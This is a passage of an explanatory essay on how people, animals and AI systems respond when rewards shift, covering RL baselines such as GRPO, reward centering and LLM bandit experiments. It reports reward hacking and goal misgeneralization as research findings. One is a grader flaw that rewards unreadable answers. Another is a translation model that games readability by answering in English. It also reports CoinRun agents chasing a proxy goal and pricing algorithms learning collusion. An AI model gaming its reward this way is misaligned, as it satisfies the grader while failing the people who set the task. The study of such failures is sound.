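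A reward-maximising learner cannot show this effect. When a reward falls from 60 to 30, its estimate approaches 30 from above, so it never values the reward less than a learner that has always received 30. A learner with a fixed aspiration doesn't show the effect either, because it judges 30 the same whatever came before. A learner with a moving aspiration does, because 30 disappoints it if it is used to 60 but satisfies it if it is used to 30. But Tinklepaugh's monkeys had just seen the banana, so their reference point was probably what they expected under that particular cup rather than an average of past rewards.

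In 2013 John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston argued in *Science* that contrast effects can be the best response to a changing world. An animal used to plenty can expect a bad spell to end soon and save its effort for better times, whereas an animal used to scarcity risks too much by waiting.

Suppose an animal can gather a day's food in 4 hours when food is scarce and in 1 hour when it is plentiful, and food is scarce today. If it forages today and tomorrow, it works 4 hours today and either 1 or 4 tomorrow. If it rests today, it must gather two days' food tomorrow, which takes 2 or 8 hours, and it goes hungry, which is as bad for it as another hour of work. If the animal thinks there is an 80 percent chance of plenty tomorrow, it expects a total of 5.6 hours if it forages today and 4.2 if it rests, counting hunger as an hour. If it thinks the chance is 10 percent, the totals are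 7.7 and 8.4. So an animal used to plenty should rest today and the other should forage, even though both face the same conditions today.

This animal looks disappointed but is maximising its payoff over two days, so a contrast effect does not prove that an animal has an aspiration level. However, the animal must forecast how conditions will change, which neither simple learner does. The argument fits foraging effort better than it fits Tinklepaugh's monkeys, who already had the lettuce in front of them.

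### Why some people adapt quickly and others persist

Noise accounts for much of the difference between studies. Some apparent stubbornness is the time people need to gather evidence, which is longer when payoffs are noisy. Shor's subjects could recognise a change from a single payoff. In the task of Konstantinidis and colleagues, the chance of 500 points was still only 60 percent ten trials after the turning point, and distinguishing 60 percent from 50 reliably takes about 100 observations. In the experiment by Behrens and colleagues, the evidence about what had happened was inconclusive even for the ideal learner 15 trials after the chance of blue dropped from 75 to 20 percent.

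Feedback matters most when people are avoiding the option that improves. Seeing both payoffs helped participants when the risky option improved but not when it declined, because most were already choosing the declining option and could see it getting worse.

People also adapt faster if they expect change. Behrens and colleagues told their subjects that the odds depended on recent outcomes, which is close to telling them to forget old ones. Experience of change can have the same effect. The ideal learner reacted faster to later changes than to the first, and Behrens and colleagues cite evidence that rats detect changes in reward better if they have experienced changes before.

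A good memory can delay adaptation. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe an experiment by Lejarraga and colleagues in which groups made better choices than the average individual while payoffs were stable, but adapted less well after a sudden change. The proposed explanation is that groups remember more of the past.

The effect of stakes is less clear. Participants in Konstantinidis and colleagues' study earned an average bonus of 26 cents, while those in Behrens and colleagues' study played for £10 or £20 and adapted well. Airlines had far more at stake than either group, yet they persisted. Higher stakes improved learning in Bavard and colleagues' experiment, but payoffs there did not change. None of these studies varied the stakes around a hidden change, so they can't show whether more money would have made anyone adapt sooner.

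Beliefs about control may explain why success in business leads to persistence when success in a simple laboratory task often doesn't. A manager who credits good results to a sound strategy can dismiss the first bad ones as bad luck, and so mistake change for noise. Participants who made the same mistake in Fang and Piray's study scored higher on gambling problems. Someone choosing between coloured rectangles in a laboratory has little reason to believe that skill produced the last success.

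### Is it reward learning at all?

More basically, much of what looks like learning from reward may be short-term memory combined with habit. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, reanalysed seven data sets covering 594 participants. In most of these data sets, participants learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures. They received truthful feedback and knew that the correct keys would not change within a block.

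The test examines which of a picture's two wrong keys participants press when they make a mistake. A learner that uses negative feedback should avoid the wrong key it has already tried. Participants did this when there were two or three pictures, but in four of the five data sets that went up to six, their mistakes with six pictures hardly depended on which wrong key they had tried before. Late in learning, participants in two data sets even repeated old mistakes more often than they pressed the other wrong key. Models in which people slowly learn the value of each key could not reproduce this, even when Collins made the slow-learning part ignore negative feedback completely.

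The model that fitted best combines working memory and habit. Working memory stores recent outcomes immediately, but holds only a few and soon loses them. Each time the person presses a key for a picture, the habit of pressing that key for that picture grows stronger, whether or not the key was correct. This resembles Thorndike's law of exercise without his law of effect. With habit alone, the person would never learn which key is correct. But if working memory leads them to press the correct key often enough, that habit becomes the strongest, and the result looks much like learning from reward.

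Collins did not test a hidden change, but the model implies how people should respond to one. Suppose someone has chosen A for so long that habit always favours it, and then B becomes the correct choice. Memory notices at once and favours B. If memory controls a share m of choices and habit the rest, then

chance of choosing B = m + (1 − m) × strength of the habit for B

In this example, the habit moves a tenth of the way towards whichever action the person takes. When the person has little else to remember, m might be 0.5. Half of all choices then go to B immediately, and 90 percent do after about 32 trials. When memory is overloaded and m is only 0.1, it takes about 59 trials for half the choices to go to B, and about 219 for 90 percent. The same person could look flexible in one task and stubborn in another, even with the same aspirations and step size. Each return to A also strengthens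 the habit for A, even though A no longer pays.

The habit model can be tested against learning from reward by comparing two people who have chosen A equally often, where A paid one of them 100 and the other 60. If they were reward-maximising learners, the one paid 100 would persist longer after A's payoff falls, whereas habit would make both persist equally long. The finding that successful companies persist more supports the reward explanation, unless success also led them to repeat their strategies more often.

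Other recent work also gives memory a larger role. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found that a few gradually updated values could not explain a large set of human choices, and that successful models needed a richer memory of the past. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a model of how people chose among four options that paid 1 to 100 points. In this model, the latest payoff completely replaces the old value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent payoffs.

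That model behaves much like a learner with a moving aspiration. If recent payoffs have averaged 60 and A suddenly yields 30, A's value drops to 30 while the other options' values stay near 60, so the person is likely to leave A after a single payoff. If only B improves, nothing in the model changes until the person tries B.

Collins leaves open the possibility that people sometimes learn values. A model that adds value learning to memory and habit fitted these data less well, but it could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes, and value learning may matter more in other tasks. The one data set with unreliable feedback, from 34 participants, also favoured memory and habit. But in all seven data sets, the correct answers stayed the same throughout each block, so a habit of repeating earlier choices did little harm once participants remembered the right ones.

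## What happens when rewards shift while an AI system is being trained?

A shift in rewards during training affects an AI system only if it changes the scores that the training method computes from those rewards. Several current methods compare each answer's reward only with the rewards for other answers to the same question, so raising or lowering all of those rewards by the same amount has no effect. A shift that changes which answers earn the highest rewards does affect the system, provided the system still sometimes produces the newly better answers.

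### The baseline as a reference point

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions in each situation. For a language model, the situation is usually a question and the action is a whole answer. The policy produces some sample answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and the training method makes each answer more or less likely according to

score = reward − baseline

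The grader may be a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, a second network that predicts how good people would find it. A positive score makes an answer more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) showed that these updates follow the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which it rises fastest. The baseline, a value subtracted from the reward before each update, is a reference point inside this reward-maximising method.

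Unlike an aspiration level, a baseline that is the same for all actions doesn't change what the policy learns on average. In the running example, suppose the policy picks A with probability 0.8, and a single number, its preference for A, sets that probability. Under the usual formula, each choice of A changes the preference by 0.2 × (reward − baseline), and each choice of B changes it by −0.8 × (reward − baseline), both multiplied by the step size.

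With a baseline of 0, A's payoff of 60 raises the preference for A by 12 and B's payoff of 40 lowers it by 32, which averages 0.8 × 12 − 0.2 × 32 = 3.2 per choice. With a baseline of 50, A's payoff raises the preference by 2, and B's below-baseline payoff raises it by 8. The average is still 3.2, but single updates vary much less. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) also uses the fact that subtracting a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

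The average update depends only on the difference between the two payoffs. After the four hidden changes, A's payoff minus B's is −10, −20, −20 and +20, so the policy correctly moves towards B in the first three cases and towards A in the last. The learners described earlier missed the second and third changes when they had no exploration or trembles. This policy detects them because it still picks B a fifth of the time, which lowers its average payoff by 4 per choice as long as the payoffs don't change.

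### Four answers and three baselines

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method, takes its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to save the memory and computation that this network requires, since it is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), subtracts the average but leaves out the division.

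Suppose four answers to one question receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so their average and standard deviation are both 0.5. The table shows the four scores before the rewards change and immediately after, when a learned baseline is still at 0.5.

| Rewards | Learned baseline, still 0.5 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1, 0, 0, 1 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
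| Minus 10: −9, −10, −10, −9 | −9.5, −10.5, −10.5, −9.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Tripled: 3, 0, 0, 3 | +2.5, −0.5, −0.5, +2.5 | +1.5, −1.5, −1.5, +1.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| Reversed: 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 | −1, +1, +1, −1 |

Subtracting 10 from every reward, or tripling them all, leaves GRPO's scores unchanged. *ViRA* (2026) proves that this holds for any shift and any positive rescaling, even if these differ between groups of answers. Dr. GRPO also cancels the shift, but tripling the rewards triples the size of its updates.

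With a learned baseline, the drop makes all four scores strongly negative. Correct answers still score 1 higher than wrong ones, but training now weakens everything the policy produces. If the baseline moves a tenth of the way to the new average of −9.5 at each update and the policy stays the same, correct answers take 29 updates to score above zero again. Until then, the policy behaves much like an aspiration-level learner that has just suffered a loss. A rise of 10 instead strengthens all four answers, including the wrong ones, and so reinforces whatever the policy was already doing.

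These pushes cancel on average, as they did in the two-action example, but over a limited number of samples they act as noise about ten times as large as the useful difference between right and wrong answers. PPO also clips its updates, which limits how far one round of training can move the policy.

Many implementations also normalise scores over the whole batch, the set of answers used in one update. The four scores after the drop average −10 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, so normalising turns them back into +1, −1, −1 and +1. Shifting every score by the same amount therefore has no effect, even though the learned baseline is out of date.

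GRPO's insensitivity to shifts is usually an advantage. *DeepSeekMath* points out that reward models typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. These comparisons determine how far apart two answers' rewards should be, but not where zero lies. A retrained reward model may therefore give every answer a lower reward for no meaningful reason, and the policy should not react. But a fault that lowers every reward does not change the updates either, so developers can find it only by looking at the raw rewards.

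The size of the rewards matters too, because training often includes a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this penalty as part of the standard GRPO implementation. When the penalty is used, tripling the rewards cuts its relative weight to a third under Dr. GRPO but leaves it unchanged under GRPO.

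While rewards are stable, the choice between these methods may matter little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several of them on school mathematics problems, training a one-billion-parameter model for 80 steps. GRPO reached 52.6 percent accuracy, and two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9 and 54.4 percent. The Dr. GRPO runs differ from each other by 1.5 points, so their leads of 0.3 and 1.8 points over GRPO may be chance. The grader never changed in these tests, so they don't show how the methods compare after a shift.

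### Shifts that affect some rewards more than others

When a reward shift affects only some questions, a method that normalises rewards over the whole batch can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose a batch contains two questions with four answers each, and the answers to each question earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The grader then subtracts 10 from every reward for the second question. If the method subtracts the batch average and divides by the batch standard deviation, the wrong answers to the first question score about +0.9 and the correct answers to the second score about −0.9. Training then makes those wrong answers more likely and those correct answers less likely. GRPO avoids this because it compares each answer only with other answers to the same question.

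Even within a single question, a drop in rewards may not affect every kind of answer. Graders often give a fixed reward to answers they cannot read. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) set this reward to 0 in some of their training. Where readable answers could earn negative rewards, they instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for unreadable answers, which could otherwise have earned more than readable ones. If a grader subtracted 10 from all readable answers but still gave unreadable ones 0, a group with one correct, two wrong and one unreadable answer would earn −9, −10, −10 and 0. Under GRPO, the unreadable answer would score +1.7 and the correct one −0.4, so training would teach the policy to write answers that the grader cannot read.

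When the reward is a sum of several parts, changing the weight of one part can also reverse GRPO's scores. Suppose the four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1 for correctness and 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 for readability. The totals are 1, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, and GRPO's scores are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If readability alone now counts three times as much, the totals become 1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1, and all four scores change sign. Tripling the whole reward would have left the scores the same.

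In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) showed that GRPO tends to optimise whichever part of the reward varies most. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model answered in easy English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words.

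To fix this, they normalise each part of the reward separately before adding the parts together. This raised accuracy slightly, to 0.66, and readability to 0.69. Rescaling one part then has no effect, but the method also cannot respond to a deliberate change in how much that part should count. In the example with four answers, the two normalised parts cancel exactly, so the policy would learn nothing before or after the change.

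An error in one answer's reward can also change the scores of the others. If the grader mistakenly adds 100 to the first of the four answers, the rewards are 101, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation limits the first answer's score to 1.7, but the other correct answer falls from +1 to −0.56, almost level with the wrong answers at −0.58. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no score in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), however large the error.

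### Reward centering

Some systems act continuously and have no separate answers to compare. A program that admits jobs to a set of servers, for example, receives an endless stream of rewards. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) proposed that such a learner subtract its average reward from every reward it receives. In the simplest version, the average moves a small share of the way towards each new reward, just as a moving aspiration level does. But the learner uses the average to remove a large constant from its estimates, not to decide whether to keep searching.

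That constant arises because the learner estimates the value of each situation by adding up future rewards, counting each step slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 99 percent as much as the previous one, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 100. Naik and colleagues give an example with three situations whose values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centering removes the 100, leaving 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the differences that matter for choosing actions are no longer small relative to the values themselves.

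With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 8 from every reward lowers every uncentred value by 800. Naik and colleagues tested shifts of −8, −4, 4 and 8 in the server task, where the learner receives a reward of 1, 2, 4 or 8 for admitting a job, depending on its priority. Q-learning, a standard method, behaved very differently across these versions without centring, but much the same with it. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later found that centring improved performance on average in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

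In these tests, rewards were shifted from the start of each run. Naik and colleagues suggest that centering could help when rewards change, but a change midway is harder because the learner must first update its estimate of the average reward. Centering should still help in that case. Without it, the learner has to lower the value of each situation by 800, and it can do so only by gathering new experience there. Until it revisits a situation, its value for that situation stays too high. With centering, most of the correction is to the estimated average, which has to fall by 8.

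Centering is unsuitable for tasks that end, because a constant shift can change the best behaviour in them. Naik and colleagues describe a learner that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Its best policy is to reach the goal quickly, but after centering, every reward is 0 and all policies look equally good. If the grader instead added 2 to each reward, the learner would gain 1 point per step, and its best policy would be to never reach the goal. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) also notes that ignoring shifts is not desirable in such tasks.

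In language-model training, adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change which answer is best, because each answer, short or long, receives one reward at the end. If every step of reasoning received a reward, the same shift would add more to long answers and could change which answer is best.

### When different answers become better

All three versions in the table respond immediately when the ranking of the answers reverses. The two answers that used to earn 1 now get negative scores, and the other two get positive ones. None of the versions has to detect the change, because they score new samples by their new rewards and keep no record of what each answer used to earn. Only the policy's probabilities and, for a while, a learned baseline still reflect the old rewards.

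Developers sometimes change the reward model on purpose. *DeepSeekMath* describes a procedure that retrains it repeatedly during training, because the old one may no longer score the improved policy's answers well. The new training data combine the policy's own recent answers with 10 percent older data. After each round, the penalty for moving away from an earlier policy is measured from the current one instead. The policy gets no signal that the reward model has changed, so the change is hidden in the sense used here. Because the procedure uses GRPO, changing the overall level or scale of rewards has no effect, and only changes in the relative rewards of answers to the same question matter.

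Some changes in reward may be noise. In *SetGRPO*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same grader score the same answers twice. The two sets of rewards sometimes differed enough that the resulting updates pointed in opposing directions. A policy that responds immediately to every new ranking will also respond to errors like these. Small update steps average out many of these errors but also slow the response to real changes.

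### What slows relearning

A network may become worse at learning after long training. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard deep networks, trained on one task after another, learned new tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The networks kept their ability to learn if the training method continually reset a small fraction of their less-used units to random values. Since the loss built up gradually over a long series of tasks, the finding is more relevant to systems whose rewards keep changing than to those whose rewards change once.

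A lack of variety in a policy's answers can slow relearning even after one change, because training can strengthen only the answers the policy produces. Suppose an answer the policy rarely gives becomes better than its usual answer by 1 point, and the step size is 0.1. With a constant baseline and no division, the average update is proportional to the product of the two answers' probabilities. The table shows how long the policy takes, on average, to give both answers equally often.

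| Initial probability of the newly better answer | Samples until both are equally likely | Groups of 64 that include it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 65 | nearly all |
| 1% | about 1,080 | 47% |
| 0.1% | about 10,100 | 6% |

A policy that has almost stopped giving the better answer takes more than 150 times as long to recover as one that still gives it a fifth of the time. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. GRPO's division by the standard deviation helps recovery, because a single correct answer among 63 wrong ones scores 7.9, compared with 0.98 under Dr. GRPO.

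If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gives them all a score of 0. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the amount of disagreement within a group determines the size of the update. If a policy always gives the same correct answer and that answer becomes wrong, all its samples fail equally and it learns nothing from them.

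A learned baseline helps here. If the old answer always earned 1, the baseline is close to 1, so each failure now scores about −1. Training immediately makes the old answer less likely and other answers more likely, even before the policy has tried any of them. This lasts only until the baseline falls to the new reward. If all rewards drop equally, no other answer is better, and the same push away from old answers only adds noise. Just after a drop, neither this learner nor the one with an aspiration level can distinguish the two cases.

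When every answer fails, GRPO can also magnify trivial differences. If four failed answers earn 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.001 because two are slightly neater, their scores are again −1, −1, +1 and +1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses a similar effect in agents that earned small extra rewards for predictions. In groups where every attempt had failed, the division cancelled the small weight developers had given those rewards. If a change makes all the old answers fail, these small differences could steer the policy until it happens to produce an answer that works.

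The evidence on whether training itself reduces exploration is mixed. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 language models choose 50 times among ten options with unknown payoffs. When the models reasoned before choosing, the smallest tried 40 percent of the options on average and the two larger ones tried 65 percent, and they tried hardly any new options after the first ten choices. Reinforcement learning on such tasks made the models explore more, but still too little.

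Chen and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models on similar tasks with five options. The trained models earned about as much as UCB, the standard rule for stable payoffs, but they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too early and permanently miss the best option. Even models trained to imitate UCB learned greedier versions of it, which earned more on average.

The two results are compatible, since a model can try more options at first and still give up on some of them too soon. Both teams used small models and options whose payoffs stayed the same within each task. Under those conditions, giving up on an option early often works well, so training offered little reward for the continued exploration that a later change would require.

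## What happens when payoffs shift after training has stopped?

An AI system whose training has stopped keeps the same policy even if its payoffs change. A network's weights, the numbers that determine its policy, change only when a training method updates them. Normally no training method runs after deployment, and often nobody computes a reward. The system can still change its behaviour, but only in response to something it can read, such as earlier results in the same conversation or notes it has saved.

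The policy in the previous section picked A with probability 0.8, and while training continued it moved towards the better action after each of the four hidden changes. If its developers freeze it just before one of these changes, it goes on picking A 80 percent of the time. Compared with always taking the better action, it loses an average of 8 per choice after A falls, 16 after B rises (whether or not A rises too) and 4 after both fall. It still picks B about once in every five choices, but the higher payoff it gets has no effect on its later choices.

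### Fixed policies under new payoffs

In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still got past the obstacles as well as before and ran to the end of the level, but they often passed the coin without collecting it.

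Running to the end no longer earned a reward, but the agents could not detect this because their network received only the screen image and kept no record of rewards. They could have headed for the coin, which was in plain view, but in training "go right" and "go to the coin" had always earned the same reward, so training had not favoured either. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in as few as 2 percent of training levels made the failure much less common. In 2025 Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported that such rare levels have more effect if training concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. Both remedies work during training, before the policy is frozen.

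Payoffs can also change when a player faces a new rival. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), the economists Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn studied pricing algorithms that had learned, by training against each other, to keep prices above the competitive level. When the economists matched these algorithms with rivals they had not trained against, the high prices consistently broke down and play moved to the Nash equilibrium of a single round. Each policy had adapted to one rival's behaviour, and the same price brought a different profit against another. High prices survived the change of rival when the economists restricted the algorithms' strategies, which left less room to adapt to one rival.

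These agents were small networks or simple algorithms, each trained for one task. They show how a fixed policy can fail, but they are a poor guide to systems that can read a record of their own results.

### Learning within a conversation

A fixed policy can adapt if past payoffs are among its inputs. Win-stay, lose-shift, for example, is a fixed rule that changes its action after every loss. A language model's policy takes the whole conversation as input, so if the conversation lists earlier choices and their results, the model can choose differently as the list grows, although its weights stay the same. In principle it could behave like any of the learners described so far, and only experiments can show which one a particular model resembles.

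This kind of learning relies on an exact record that does not fade as long as it fits into the text the model can read. A new conversation starts without that record, so an agent that has learned over a hundred choices that B now pays 80 will go back to the habits it acquired in training unless it has saved a note. A note can also go out of date. An old note that B pays 40 keeps the agent choosing A, just as an old estimate would.

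### Three models and a game with reversals

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, tested language models on a task in which the better option kept changing. On each of 250 trials, the model chose between planets E and V and either won or lost 100 gold coins. In one phase, choosing E won 80 percent of the time and choosing V won 20 percent. In another the odds were reversed, and in a third both choices won half the time. The phases followed each other in a fixed cycle or in random order.

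A phase ended when the model had chosen the better planet in at least 7 of its last 10 trials, or after 16 trials if it had not met that criterion. In the phase with equal odds, the previously worse planet counted as the better one for this purpose. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times, but nothing marked the changes. Before every choice, the model saw a full list of its earlier choices and results, and it had to answer with a single letter.

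Wang and colleagues ran each model 200 times in each order. "Gemini-3" refers to the preview version of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model in the Gemini 3 family. The human figures come from an earlier study by other researchers, so they are a rough comparison rather than a matched control group.

| Player | Order of phases | Switched after a loss | Choices before leaving the old best planet | Regret per phase, in coins | Wins |
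|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini-3 | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | Earlier study | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

All three models repeated their choice after more than 93 percent of wins. After losses, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 switched about half as often as people did, and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly ever switched. People usually tried the new best planet within one trial of a reversal, while Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 took three to seven trials. Wang and colleagues fitted learning models to these choices and concluded that the three were slow to switch for different reasons. They found that DeepSeek-V3.2 learns almost nothing from losses, while Gemini-3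 learns from them but exaggerates the difference in value between the planets and consistently chooses the one it values more. GPT-5.2 falls in between.

Switching less often than people do is not necessarily a mistake, though. Suppose a player is confident that E is the better planet, and the odds have a 10 percent chance of swapping before each trial. After one loss, the chance that they have swapped is about 31 percent, so the player should stay with E. After a second loss in a row, the chance rises to about 68 percent, so the player should switch. Such a player switches after fewer than half of its losses. By this standard, people switch too readily, and Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 may be closer to the right rate than the comparison with people suggests.

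The regret figures give some support to this. Each choice of the worse planet adds 60 coins of regret, so Gemini-3 made about 5.3 wrong choices per uneven phase in random order, compared with 5.9 for people. People left the old planet sooner, but presumably they also left the new one after an unlucky loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 13.5 wrong choices per uneven phase in the fixed order, where no phase lasted longer than 16 trials.

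Total wins are harder to interpret. The two planets' chances of winning always add up to 100 percent, so tossing a coin on every trial would bring 125 wins on average. In the fixed order, Gemini-3 won about that many and GPT-5.2 somewhat fewer. This is partly due to the rule for ending a phase. A player who finds the better planet quickly soon faces new odds, while one who stays with the worse planet plays all 16 trials.

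Wang and colleagues also found, puzzlingly, that random order made all three models hold on to the old best planet for longer, yet reduced their regret. Their counting method probably explains part of this. They counted how many choices in a row, from the start of each uneven phase, went to the planet that had been best in the previous uneven phase. In random order, a quarter of uneven phases have the same best planet as the previous one, with an equal-odds phase in between, so staying with that planet is correct. The published formula also doesn't stop the count at the end of a phase, which is how DeepSeek-V3.2 can average 27 choices. In random order, Gemini-3 appears to hold on for 10 choices, about twice as many as it got wrong. The counts are more reliable in the fixed order, where the best planet always differs from the last one.

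### Low aspiration, slow averaging or repetition?

Several of the learners described earlier could produce this pattern of staying after wins and rarely switching after losses. A satisficing learner with an aspiration level below −100 would treat any result as good enough and never switch, and DeepSeek-V3.2 comes close to this. If the aspiration level is between −100 and +100, every loss falls short of it, so Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 could be satisficing learners that switch after only about one loss in five. A learner that averages payoffs slowly would also stay after most losses, and one that simply repeats its last choice would stay whatever the result.

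Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 repeated their last choice after more than 93 percent of wins but only 76 to 79 percent of losses, so repetition alone can't fully explain their behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated its last choice after about 96 percent of losses, so the result of that choice made little or no difference.

DeepSeek's total of 84 wins in the fixed order is still some evidence of slow averaging rather than blind repetition. A player that chose the same planet on every trial would win roughly 100 to 115 times under these rules. DeepSeek switched occasionally and did worse than if it had never switched. This can happen when a learner averages so slowly that, by the time it has seen enough losses to switch, the odds are about to reverse again.

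Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model that keeps an estimate for each planet and uses one step size after wins and another after losses. With wins counted as +1 and losses as −1, a planet that wins 80 percent of the time is worth 0.6 on average. If the estimate starts at 0.6, the step sizes fitted to the fixed order imply that it falls below zero after 2 losses in a row for Gemini-3, 4 for GPT-5.2 and 18 for DeepSeek-V3.2. For people, 1 loss is enough. DeepSeek's number is very uncertain because its step size after losses was 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.030.

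In a second version of the model, a win for one planet also lowers the estimate of the other. This effect was strong in GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 and weaker in people. With the values fitted to GPT-5.2 in the fixed order, a first win raises the estimate of the chosen planet by 0.26 and lowers that of the other by 0.23. Wang and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, because the language model lowers its estimate of an option it has not tried. In their task, however, the inference is reasonable, because one planet gets worse whenever the other gets better. It would lead to wrong estimates where options change independently, as when both payoffs rise in the running example.

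Both versions assume that the player learns values. Wang and colleagues did not fit a satisficing model or one with a habit of repeating choices, and they acknowledge that their estimates of how closely each model's choices follow its learned values could include the effect of such a habit. The overall rate of switching after a loss doesn't distinguish the kinds of learner either, because each can produce the same rate. Players' responses to several losses in a row are more informative, as the table shows for three invented players.

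| Player | Switches after 1st loss | After 2nd loss in a row | After 3rd loss in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages payoffs, with the values fitted to Gemini-3 in the fixed order | 20% | 71% | 93% |
| Satisfices, and responds to 22% of disappointments | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| Repeats from habit, which grows by a tenth with each choice | 22% | 20% | 18% |

The first row assumes that the player values its current planet at 0.6 and the other at 0. For the averaging player, losses add up. The satisficing player with a fixed aspiration level responds to each loss as it did to the first, and the habitual player's tendency to stay grows a little each time it stays. Wang and colleagues had the data to calculate these rates for all three models, but they report only the average over all losses.

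Another test would add 200 coins to every result, so that a win brings 300 and a loss 100. An averaging player with settled estimates would choose as before. A satisficing player with a fixed aspiration of 0 would stop switching. To isolate habit, researchers could write the history of choices and results themselves, which is possible with a language model but not with a person. They could give the model two histories in which E was chosen equally often but won more often in one. If the model is equally likely to stay with E after both, it is repeating past choices regardless of how often they won.

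### Payoffs that drift

Small, continual changes are a different problem from sudden reversals, because a learner can't detect them from any single payoff. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), by Zhang and colleagues, compared language models with 31 men who had played four slot machines for 300 rounds in an earlier study. Each machine's average payoff drifted at random, independently of the others, so a player who stays with one machine knows less and less about the other three.

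Zhang and colleagues tested some of the models in two ways, telling them either to think out loud before choosing or to answer without explaining. For models with built-in reasoning, they compared more thinking with less. They then fitted a choice model that expresses two tendencies in points. One is directed exploration, measured as the value a player attaches to each point of uncertainty about a machine. This value is positive if the player seeks out machines it knows little about. The other is the value of playing the same machine again. The table gives some of the results from their *Online Appendix for “Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans”*.

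| Player | Regret over 300 rounds | Value per point of uncertainty | Value of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,509 | +0.9 | +5.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, answer only | 3,686 | −6.1 | +10.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1,504 | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, answer only | 3,089 | −4.4 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 1,678 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 1,532 | −2.5 | −2.0 |
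| o3-mini, little thinking | 3,064 | −6.6 | +12.1 |
| o3-mini, much thinking | 1,804 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| UCB | 2,308 | −10.0 | −2.5 |

Thinking reduced regret by 31 to 59 percent in the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. With thinking, three models did about as well as people, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a regret of 1,551. But the value of uncertainty was negative for every model in every condition, so on this measure the models avoided machines they had not tried for a long time. The journal version of *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* concludes that models struggle to match people's directed exploration when payoffs change, even where their regret is similar.

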